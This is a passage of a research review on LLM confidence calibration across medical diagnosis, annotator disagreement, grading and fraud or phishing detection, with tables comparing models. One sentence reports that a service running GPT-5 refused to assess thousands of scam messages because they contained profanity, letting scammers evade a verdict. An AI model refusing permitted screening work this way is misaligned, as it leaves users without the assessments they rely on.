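Many peer-reviewed studies use exam questions without removing any clinical information. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. The models' average confidence was only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. GPT-4o, which had the largest difference, averaged 63 percent confidence and 74 percent accuracy, while Qwen2-7B averaged 76 percent confidence and 46 percent accuracy.

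Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested models on radiology reports. xAI's Grok gave 69 percent of its answers a confidence of 10 out of 10, and no model's confidence correlated with accuracy above 0.124.

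Newer models have lower calibration errors. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. However, GPT-5's accuracy varied so little between specialties that if it had given its overall accuracy, 91 percent, as its confidence on every question, its average ECE would have been about 0.04 or less.

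### Warnings that information is missing

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) set out to test models when clinical information is missing, but it never removed any facts about a patient. The researchers gave five models 500 MedMCQA questions, first as written and then with one of three warnings added. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest was that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty. In a separate test, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table gives accuracy and then average stated confidence, in percent. In the last column, choosing the new option counts as correct.

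| Model | No warning | Mild | Stronger | Strongest | Right option deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 / 81 | 82 / 81 | 82 / 81 | 84 / 80 | 19 / 69 |
| GPT-4o | 78 / 91 | 80 / 90 | 80 / 90 | 80 / 90 | 38 / 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 / 90 | 72 / 89 | 70 / 89 | 68 / 86 | 37 / 87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 / 91 | 77 / 93 | 76 / 90 | 75 / 90 | 16 / 97 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 / 99 | 50 / 99 | 50 / 98 | 50 / 97 | 24 / 100 |

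With the warnings added, the questions still contained all their facts and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated model's average confidence should have stayed the same. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead treat the models' steady confidence as a failure to recognize uncertainty. Four of the five models were overconfident with or without a warning.

Deleting the right option tests whether a model can detect that the answer is missing. Anthropic's base models were poor at this in 2022. The new option is also slightly misleading, because the patient's details still point to an answer. GPT-5 seldom chose it, but its average confidence fell by 12 points. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence (80 percent or more) on only 19 percent of the questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4o. Llama's confidence rose. The published results for Llama are not fully consistent, because they show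 high-confidence wrong answers on 83 percent of questions but wrong answers of any kind on only 80 percent.

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) also found that models have trouble adjusting their confidence and recognizing questions that lack necessary information. A reply, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), argues that these may be separate abilities. GPT-5's results fit that view, because its confidence fell even though it rarely chose the option for acknowledging a problem.

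### Taking sections out of the file

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) removed evidence from two sets of cases. The first set came from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, and consisted of real emergency admissions of patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The second was adapted from the US medical licensing exam, and the model had to name the diagnosis without a list of options. Every version of a case included the patient's history, but other sections, such as the physical examination, scans and laboratory tests, varied between versions. The model was not told that a section was missing.

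For each version, the researchers sampled ten answers to see how often the model was right. In a separate prompt, they asked the model for the probability that it could answer correctly from the information available.

Ordinary calibration can't show whether confidence follows the evidence. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time with the full file and 50 percent of the time without the scan. If it states 70 percent in both cases, it is perfectly calibrated over an equal mixture of the two, but its confidence takes no account of the missing scan. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error splits into two parts. For a single patient, with $c_s$ as the confidence and $p_s$ as the chance of being right for version $s$ of the file, and bars for averages over the $m$ versions, their result is equivalent to

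$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (c_s-p_s)^2 = (\bar c-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_s\big[(c_s-\bar c)-(p_s-\bar p)\big]^2$$

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Only a confidence that changes with the evidence can reduce the second part.

The study therefore measures how strongly changes in confidence correlate with changes in accuracy as evidence is added to a patient's file. For stated confidence, the correlation was only about 0.10 to 0.25 on the real records and 0.29 to 0.37 on the exam cases.

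The result for the real records is partly due to the task, because the patient's history was often enough to choose among four diseases. The models averaged 81 to 83 percent accuracy across all versions. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, accuracy changed by no more than one answer in ten in about three quarters of the comparisons, a difference that chance alone could produce. The exam cases are less realistic but better evidence here, because removing a section from them can make a large difference.

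The researchers then trained the models on files with different sections missing. The confidence they trained was a token probability: the model's probability of choosing to answer now instead of seeking more information. After training, the correlation was 0.39 to 0.47 on the real records and 0.47 to 0.63 on the exam cases. One exam case concerned a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray can show a blockage, but only a biopsy confirms the disease. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

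| Information given | Right answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Before training, the model was almost certain of its diagnosis with or without the biopsy result. After training, it was still overconfident without the result, but requiring 90 percent confidence for a diagnosis would have made it wait for the biopsy.

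### When confidence does fall

The best evidence that stated confidence falls appropriately when information is missing comes from Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*. They showed GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 six different amounts of the information in 583 cases, from 1 to 100 percent, and asked for a diagnosis without giving options. The three sets of cases were simulated patients, doctor-patient dialogues and exam cases. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose and fell almost exactly in line with its accuracy, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on all three sets. Llama's correlations were 0.87 to 0.97.

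Each of these correlations compares only six pairs of averages, and a high correlation doesn't mean that confidence changed by the right amount. If accuracy rose steadily from 20 to 60 percent and confidence from 85 to 95, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would be badly overconfident throughout. Stated confidence was also a weak guide to whether a particular diagnosis was right, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4.1. Confidence therefore seems to reflect roughly how much information a file contains, but not whether it contains the information needed to diagnose the patient. That would explain why the correlations were so much lower when Li and colleagues compared versions of the same patient's file.

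Ren and colleagues also tested an agent that questioned simulated patients until its confidence passed a cutoff. When the agent used stated confidence, the average consultation lasted 25 utterances and 36 percent of the diagnoses were right. When it used average token probability, it stopped after about five utterances and 24 percent were right. Stated confidence evidently stayed low long enough for the agent to collect useful information, although a different cutoff would have changed both consultation lengths.

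Stated confidence also changed when it shouldn't have. When the researchers added a paraphrase of one or two earlier exchanges, with no new information, Llama's stated confidence in the same case typically varied by almost half its average value.

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more limited support. In simulated oral exams, the models whose confidence changed most as they gathered information also tended to improve most in accuracy.

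### Diagnosing too early

A model can also show that it considers its evidence sufficient by diagnosing when it could have waited. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,050 published case reports one finding at a time, with about 26 findings per case. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three AI models had independently marked the point where the evidence ruled out all but the right diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

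Seven models took the test with and without a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before acting. They answered too early in 25 to 99 percent of cases without it and in 94 to 99.7 percent with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 71 to 29 percent when it used the thinking mode. An early diagnosis can be sensible if it is very likely to be right, but accuracy this low shows that many of these diagnoses were not.

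The models often had the necessary medical knowledge. When the researchers made them wait until the marked point, accuracy on the cases they had answered too early rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. Larger and newer models answered too early less often, but they sometimes kept waiting after they had enough evidence. The study recorded decisions and token probabilities, so it does not show what confidence the models would have stated. Still, it suggests that more reasoning does not necessarily make a model more cautious. Reasoning models were better calibrated on the lifespan questions, but they could not wait for more facts there.

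Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a similar weakness in a study of 21 models and 29 written cases. The models were often much better at giving the final diagnosis than at keeping several possibilities open.

### Real patients and two specialists

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive care specialists on the records of 216 real patients. All had bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, which can cause a dangerous loss of blood flow to the brain days later. The model and the specialists estimated this risk from the first day's data, then again after adding data from day three and day five.

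The model discriminated about as well as the specialists, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75 compared with 0.71 to 0.76. It also stated its confidence in each risk estimate, but about 25 percent of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. Predicting that no patient would develop the complication would have been wrong only slightly more often, about 30 percent of the time, because 60 of the 201 patients with a clear outcome developed it.

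This was a forecast as well as a medical judgment, so the outcome would have been somewhat uncertain even with a complete record of the first five days. The study also excluded patients who died or moved to another hospital before day five, so its records were more complete than those a doctor would have for all new patients.

### A hidden piece in a chess variant

Sometimes the available evidence hardly helps, and the right response is low confidence. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested this with Regent Chess, a variant in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, called the Regent. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent, with "some other" piece as an option. The software recorded the Regent's true location.

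In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces it had rated at least 50 percent likely to be the Regent, and only one was. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24 such captures, and in 4 of 10 when it could write longer responses. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8, too few captures to tell whether it was overconfident.

The Regent may have been almost impossible to locate, so the low hit rate doesn't mean that the models missed a solution. Once the rules no longer determined which piece it was, none of the prediction methods that Joshi tried reliably beat giving every remaining piece the same probability. With ten pieces left, that would be 10 percent each. Flash-Lite's mistake was to state high confidence when it had little basis for choosing any piece. The same model was slightly underconfident on unknowable trivia, but the form of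 those questions made it obvious that it would have to guess. This is less obvious with a chessboard, which shows plenty of information, even if little of it helps to find the Regent.

Joshi argues that this is more than general overconfidence, because high-confidence captures account for about 99 percent of the gap between Flash-Lite's Brier score and the score it would get by assigning equal probabilities. That figure is weak evidence for the claim, since the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily in any setting. Flash-Lite was also the worst-calibrated model on ConfidenceBench, so its result may not hold for better models.

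A good outcome can hide this kind of mistake. In one game, the model gave a 70 percent probability to the Regent being on one square, 20 percent to a second, and none to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the Regent.

### Noticing that the file is incomplete

A model may respond well when told that information is missing but fail to notice a gap that the text doesn't mention. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested this with questions about the order of events in clinical notes. Its system used two gates, components that decide whether to answer or abstain. When a note stated that it had no timing information, both gates abstained. The researchers then deleted the timing clues from 81 other notes without saying so in the text. Accuracy fell from 94 to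 59 percent, but a gate trained to detect missing evidence kept answering at its normal rate.

The amount of material can also mislead a model. Li and colleagues tested models on questions that required three linked paragraphs from Wikipedia. Before training, models given only the first two paragraphs averaged 71 percent confidence but got only 6 percent of the answers right. Confidence here was measured from token probabilities, but an agent could be similarly overconfident after reading hundreds of routine invoices and no delivery record.

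Detecting missing information requires some standard for what a complete file would contain. MedConf, a method from Ren and colleagues, builds in this step. Before stating its confidence, the model proposes a diagnosis, looks up its usual symptoms, and marks each one as supported by the patient's information, contradicted by it or missing. For GPT-4.1, this raised the AUROC from 0.63–0.68 to 0.67–0.80. In the simulated consultations, the agent reached the same 36 percent accuracy after 18 utterances instead of 25.

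Ordinary exam questions can't test this ability because they already include everything needed for the answer. MedConf also depends on medical references that describe how each disease usually appears. An agent investigating a supplier may have no comparable list of the documents that should be in the file.

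## Subjective judgments and questions on which people disagree

If people who have read the same evidence still disagree about whether a statement is misleading, more documents won't settle the question the way a missing scan can settle a diagnosis. Suppose six of ten qualified reviewers call a statement misleading and four do not. If the majority view counts as the right answer, a model that answers "misleading" with 95 percent confidence gets a Brier score of 0.0025. A model that gives the same answer with 60 percent confidence gets a much worse score of 0.16, although 60 percent is the share of reviewers who agree with it.

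Whether 95 percent is too high depends on which event it refers to. If 60 percent of all qualified reviewers would call the statement misleading, the chance that the next reviewer will do so is 60 percent. The chance that most of a randomly chosen panel will do so is 68 percent for a panel of five and about 98 percent for a panel of 101. A user who reads "misleading, 95 percent" can't tell which of these probabilities the figure refers to, and will probably assume that hardly anyone disagrees. A small panel's vote is also an imprecise measure of opinion among all reviewers. Even if reviewers were evenly split, more than a third of ten-person panels would have at least six votes for "misleading".

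### Why a perfect model would fail

Baan and colleagues base their case against the usual measure on a hypothetical classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. This one knows exactly how people's votes divide on every text and gives those shares as its probabilities. Its most probable category is always the majority's choice, so its accuracy is 100 percent. But its confidence is below 100 percent wherever people disagree. With $m(x)$ as the majority's share of the votes on text $x$, its calibration error is

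$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \text{average of } m(x)$$

This classifier describes people's views as accurately as possible, yet it scores worse the more they disagree. To get a perfect score, it would have to state 100 percent confidence every time.

The researchers confirmed this on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 votes each. Voters decided whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one pair, the first sentence says that an elderly woman is making a design on a loom, and the second says that she is sewing. The votes split 35, 34 and 31. On the part of ChaosNLI that the researchers used, the perfect classifier had an ECE of 0.25, so the majority averaged 75 percent of the votes. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, had an ECE of 0.14 and therefore looked better calibrated than the perfect classifier.

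Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its ECE to 0.03 but hardly brought its probabilities closer to the votes. To measure closeness, Baan and colleagues take half the total difference between the model's probabilities $f_c$ and the shares of people $\pi_c$ who chose each category $c$:

$$\text{DistCE} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c - \pi_c|$$

For the disputed statement, a prediction of 95 percent is at a distance of 0.35 from the votes, and a prediction of 60 percent is at a distance of zero. RoBERTa's average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Predictions based on 20 of the 100 votes came far closer than either version of the model. The researchers also propose two looser measures. One compares how evenly the model's probabilities and the votes are spread. The other checks only whether the model and the votes rank the categories in the same order, so it would not penalize the 95 percent prediction.

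The argument shows that calibration against the majority is the wrong test for a model that is supposed to report what share of people hold each view, but the test may still suit other purposes. The perfect classifier can identify the majority view, so 60 percent would be an error if someone asked it for the probability that most people would call the statement misleading. Researchers have to decide which question they are asking, and state it in the prompt, before they can say a number is too high.

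### When disagreement is a mistake

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further and argues that, where people are genuinely uncertain, the distribution of their labels is the ground truth. One reply is that some labels are wrong. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experiences from disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which a better procedure could remove.

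*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such mistakes are. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense. They did not uphold 11 percent of their own explanations.

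The paper reports errors in 37.6 percent of the pairs, but that figure must count every pair with at least one explanation that the annotator who wrote it did not uphold. The paper formally defines a label as an error only if annotators upheld none of their own explanations for it. By that stricter definition, 129 of 878 labels were errors, affecting at most 26 percent of the pairs. Some annotators may also have changed their minds after reading other people's reasons, which doesn't mean they had made a mistake.

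People can disagree even about what counts as a mistake. In one pair of sentences, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first, and can cost as much as $5 according to the second. One annotator labeled the second sentence correct, but all four annotators later rejected the explanation for that label. Another labeled it incorrect because the text mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this explanation too, but two of the others accepted it. After the researchers removed the errors, each pair still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from 1.76, so much of the disagreement was not due to carelessness.

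A model that matched the raw votes would also reproduce the annotators' mistakes. Suppose everyone who reads a text carefully finds it harmless, but one annotator in ten chooses between "offensive" and "harmless" at random. About 5 percent of the votes will be for "offensive", and a model that states 5 percent is predicting random clicks rather than anyone's opinion of the text.

The overall split can also hide who disagrees with whom. A 60/40 split could mean that every reviewer finds the statement borderline, or that two professions read it in opposite ways. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping consistent differences between groups. The method recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes, but this result comes from synthetic data, where the true labels were known.

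A single percentage can't convey all of this information. For forecasts, Dai and colleagues trained their correcting model to produce a distribution of probabilities, fitted to the spread of human forecasts. The distribution is narrow if every forecaster says 60 percent and wide if their forecasts range from 20 to 95 percent, even when the average is the same. Its width predicted forecasting errors more reliably than stated confidence did. Dai and colleagues could test this because the outcomes eventually became known, but no later outcome will settle a dispute over whether a statement is misleading.

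### Do models know where people disagree?

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models the annotators' guidelines and asked what share of annotators would choose a particular label. The labels concerned hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The models had between 8 and 671 billion parameters.

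The researchers also had each model label a text ten times and counted the answers. In 95 percent of matched comparisons, a model's uncertainty followed people's more closely when it was asked for the share directly. Even then, the average correlation was only about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the labels.

To test the effect of reasoning training, they compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary assistants built on the same base models. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, across model sizes and five sets of labels, for texts that strongly divided people.

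| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, direct answer | 26 points | 24 points |
| Ordinary assistant, step-by-step working | 21 points | 24 points |
| Reasoning model | 25 points | 26 points |

On average, the reasoning models that Ni and colleagues tested predicted disagreement less well than ordinary assistants that worked step by step. Without examples, they did slightly better than assistants that answered directly. These averages support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that reasoning training harms the prediction of disagreement. On a random sample of texts, where people mostly agreed, the results were mixed. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely helped.

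All the gaps are large. The researchers chose texts on which the minority had between a third and a half of the votes, so always answering "50 percent" would have been at most 17 points off, which is better than every average in the table. The comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told that all the texts were contested, but gaps this large mean that they often treated divided cases as clear.

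When the researchers read a few dozen cases closely, they found that the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the ordinary assistants considered people's different backgrounds. Training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, could explain this. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) had a reasoning model predict the distribution of labels several times and kept the prediction with the best-rated reasoning, but concluded that the method does not yet work for disagreement.

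Newer models also follow human disagreement only weakly. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each. The spread of each model's labels correlated with the spread of people's labels at only 0.20 to 0.24. A small model fine-tuned on the same collection reached 0.47, so noise in the human labels probably doesn't fully explain the low correlations, although that model may have trained on some of the same comments. The four models matched people best on emotions that writers tend to name outright, such as gratitude, and much less well on ones that depend on context, such as approval. The study measured the models' uncertainty by counting repeated answers, and asking them to state it as a number might have worked better.

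Results were more encouraging on questions about legal philosophy. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain when three human annotators agreed less. For most models, the most common mismatch was choosing "Unknown/Hard to Say" when a person took a side. Here the models seem to have been too hesitant, perhaps because the prompt offered an easy way to express doubt.

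### Training a model to report the split

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a model to state a confidence that matches the share of annotators who agree with its label. The model judges whether a text is sarcastic, positive or offensive, and then states its confidence, from 50 to 100 percent. Part of its reward is 1 minus the distance between its probabilities and the annotators' votes. For the disputed statement, stating 95 percent would earn the model 0.65, and stating 60 percent, which matches the votes, would earn it 1. The researchers report that the method reduces overconfidence on borderline texts and keeps the labels about as accurate as before.

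This reward has a flaw when only a few people label each text, as in these collections, which have three to six annotators per text. Suppose nine in ten people would call a type of text offensive. Five annotators will all call such a text offensive 59 percent of the time ($0.9^5$). A model that states 90 percent will be 11.8 points away from the votes on average, while one that states 100 percent will be only 10 points away. The reward therefore gives a higher score to the overconfident number. DistCE has the same flaw, although Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule. The effect is tiny with 100 votes per text, and squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, would remove it.

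### People and chatbots on five tasks

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people and chatbots on both future events and questions with known answers. They ran five experiments between late 2023 and early 2025:

- **Football:** the winners of professional American football games over ten weeks.
- **Oscars:** the winners in nine categories, predicted the day before the ceremony.
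- **Sketches:** the words that 20 quick drawings represented, as in the game Pictionary.
- **Popular culture:** 22 questions asking whether a number was higher or lower than a given value.
- **University life:** 30 similar questions about an unnamed university, based on data that was not online.

Participants gave their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. In the last three experiments, they also did a short practice round and then predicted their score. The table converts the scores to percentages. AUROC is based on the confidence in individual answers.

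| Task | Participant | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 61% | | 59% | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT | 66% | | 67% | 0.55 |
| | Bard (now Gemini) | 57% | | 66% | 0.60 |
| Oscars | People | 41% | | 48% | 0.58 |
| | ChatGPT | 58% | | 65% | 0.75 |
| | Gemini | 68% | | 68% | 0.58 |
| Sketches | People | 62% | 66% | 64% | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT | 63% | 66% | 80% | 0.76 |
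| | Gemini | 5% | 50% | 72% | 0.74 |
| Popular culture | People | 52% | 51% | 44% | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT | 63% | 78% | 78% | 0.57 |
| | Gemini | 45% | 67% | 75% | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 73% | 64% | 68% | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku | 60% | 67% | 62% | 0.48 |
| University life | People | 52% | 60% | 56% | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT | 54% | 76% | 76% | 0.54 |
| | Gemini | 56% | 59% | 67% | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 64% | 63% | 68% | 0.52 |
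| | Claude Haiku | 47% | 60% | 58% | 0.54 |

ChatGPT overestimated its score by 1 point when predicting football and 7 when predicting the Oscars, but by 15 to 22 points on the three tasks with known answers. This doesn't establish that chatbots are more realistic about the future, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 for the two prediction tasks, GPT-4 for the sketches and GPT-4o for the trivia. The prediction tasks also involved few outcomes. Gemini's average estimate for the Oscars exactly matched its average score, but all 15 of its runs predicted the same nine awards.

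Identifying the sketches is the most subjective of the five judgments, since a hurried drawing can suggest several things, but there is a right answer, which is the word the artist was trying to draw. Gemini recognized about 5 percent of the sketches and then estimated that it had recognized 72 percent. Still, it tended to be more confident in its few correct guesses than in its wrong ones. ChatGPT and people tended to be more confident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.88 between their average confidence in each word.

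Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's announcement of the study, that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterward. That is true of the sketches, where people's estimates were off by an average of 2.95 sketches before the round and 2.36 after it, while ChatGPT's error rose from 1.47 to 3.67 and Gemini's from 9.10 to 13.47. On trivia, however, Claude Haiku's estimates improved in both experiments and Claude Sonnet's in one, while people's improved only marginally on university life and not significantly on popular culture. Neither the people nor the models saw the right answers during the main rounds, so any improvement had to come from the experience of answering.

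### Grading against a rubric

Automated grading involves judgment against a written standard. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a question, a student's answer and one item from a rubric, such as a point the answer should explain. Each model decided whether the answer satisfied the item and rated its confidence from 1 to 10, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A school could then accept the high-confidence grades and send the rest to a teacher.

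Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five repeated answers and 0.235 for token probability. Repeated answers did poorly because all five were the same 89.5 percent of the time. They had separated right from wrong answers far better on grade-school mathematics in 2023, so the best way to measure confidence depends on the task. These are the average results for stated confidence from the four models with at least 70 billion parameters:

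| Student answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Grades a school could accept at a 10 percent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chemistry answers | 74% | 0.15 | 0.61 | 4% |
| Short science answers | 78% | 0.12 | 0.64 | 31% |
| Short electronics answers | 74% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 17% |

If the school allowed only 5 percent of the grades it accepted to be wrong, it could accept only 19.5 percent of all the grades, even with the best result. Part of the reason is the familiar bunching at high values, with 86 percent of the stated confidences and token probabilities above 0.8.

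The best-calibrated model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had an average ECE of 0.10. Its Brier scores were 0.182, 0.162 and 0.196 on the three sets. If it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, it would have scored 0.187, 0.165 and 0.191, so varying its confidence between grades barely improved the score on two sets and made it slightly worse on the third. Having it reason more or less changed its ECE by less than 0.01. A Qwen model trained to think at length was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on the long chemistry answers but worse on both sets of short answers.

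The collections record one official mark for each answer and rubric item, so these results don't separate a model's mistakes from cases where two teachers would disagree. If teachers split 60/40 on whether a vague answer satisfies the rubric, a model that states 60 percent confidence has described that split correctly, but the scoring still counts its grade as either right or wrong. Several teachers would have to mark the same answers independently to show how many of the errors are of this kind.

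## Whether fraud or other misconduct is occurring

There is almost no direct evidence on how well language models' stated confidence matches reality when they judge financial fraud. No published study appears to have asked models for the probability that a transaction or a set of books is fraudulent, or that a money-laundering alert is genuine, and then checked those probabilities against settled cases. The closest calibration tests involve phishing emails, court rulings and faked images. Studies of financial fraud usually count hits and false alarms instead of measuring calibration.

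### Phishing emails, court rulings and faked evidence

The closest match is a test of phishing, in which a sender poses as someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 1,500 emails, 49 percent of them phishing. The models saw the sender's address, the subject line and a few facts such as the number of spelling mistakes, but not the message itself. Each model chose "phishing" or "legitimate" and stated its confidence. The last column shows the Brier score each model would have received by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

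| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant at own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 79% | 0.16 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76% | 0.18 | 0.201 | 0.181 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 0.22 | 0.232 | 0.198 |

All three models did worse than their constant. The paper doesn't report average confidence, but the false alarms suggest the models' probabilities of phishing were too high. Gemini's published scores imply that it caught about 682 of the 740 phishing emails and also flagged about 299 of the 760 legitimate ones. The sample reply in the prompt had a confidence of 0.95, which may have raised the confidence the models stated. The emails came from an individual contributor to Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and nobody has documented how that person labeled them.

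*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models read the facts of each case and stated the probability that the Court had found at least one violation. The Court had found one in exactly half of the cases. Claude's ECE was 0.158 and GPT-5.5's was 0.205. Their AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.85, but a simple word-counting program trained on 9,000 other cases ranked the cases about as well. The judgments are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

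Saka's sample has equal numbers of violations and non-violations, but the Court found a violation in 89.8 percent of the full set of 1,000 cases. A model whose predictions reflected that rate would reasonably favor "violation" and would then look overconfident on the balanced sample.

In another of Saka's experiments, using the wrong base rate made calibration much worse. The models scored each paragraph of a case separately, and a pipeline combined the scores using the 89.8 percent base rate. The ECE rose to about 0.46 for both models, while a plain average of the same scores kept it at 0.16 or below. Saka says the mismatch pushes the results toward "violation". But the published formula for updating the odds would push them away from it, because the formula treats every paragraph scored below 89.8 percent as evidence against a violation, and a typical case has 20 to 25 paragraphs.

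An agent checking invoices may also have to judge whether a scanned document is genuine. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked four models whether images presented as legal evidence were real or synthetic, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model gave a confidence of 6 or 7 for at least 87 percent of its answers. The models' average confidence ranged from 6.4 to 6.8, compared with 5.18 for people.

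All four models were less accurate when they were more confident. GPT-5.1 was right 65 percent of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29 percent at level 7, which is worse than guessing. The study also combined each answer and its confidence into a single score for how synthetic the image looked. These scores contained more usable information about which images were fake than the models' answers and confidence levels suggested.

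*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted how often AI assistants reached a wrong legal conclusion while stating a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. This happened in 31.7 percent of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT. These percentages don't measure how accurate the assistants were when they were that confident, which also depends on how many correct conclusions received a 9 or 10.

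### Transactions, laundering alerts and company accounts

In most work on scams, models give only a category. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) lets models answer "Scam", "Clean" or "Uncertain", and *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) has them answer "SCAM" or "NOT SCAM". In the second study, the commercial service running GPT-5 refused to assess 6,149 of 175,430 scam messages because of content such as profanity, so a scammer could avoid a verdict by including profanity. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini mislabeled 351 of 1,426 legitimate messages (about a quarter) as scams.

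*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) came closer to asking for a probability. The study had six open models rate the probability of fraud in payment transactions from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. Unlike most studies, it kept the original share of fraud in each of its four datasets, and it tested 8,000 transactions from each. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, first with only the transaction and then with 20 similar past transactions labeled as fraud or not. XGBoost, a conventional prediction program, was also a comparison in the census study. In each pair, the first figure is the share of flags that were right and the second is the share of frauds caught.

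| Dataset | Share of fraud | Transaction only | With 20 past cases | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, real | 0.17% | 1% / 64% | 33% / 64% | 92% / 86% |
| Credit cards, simulated | 6.0% | 8% / 77% | 63% / 46% | 32% / 92% |
| Payments, real | 3.5% | 3% / 8% | 64% / 68% | 67% / 82% |
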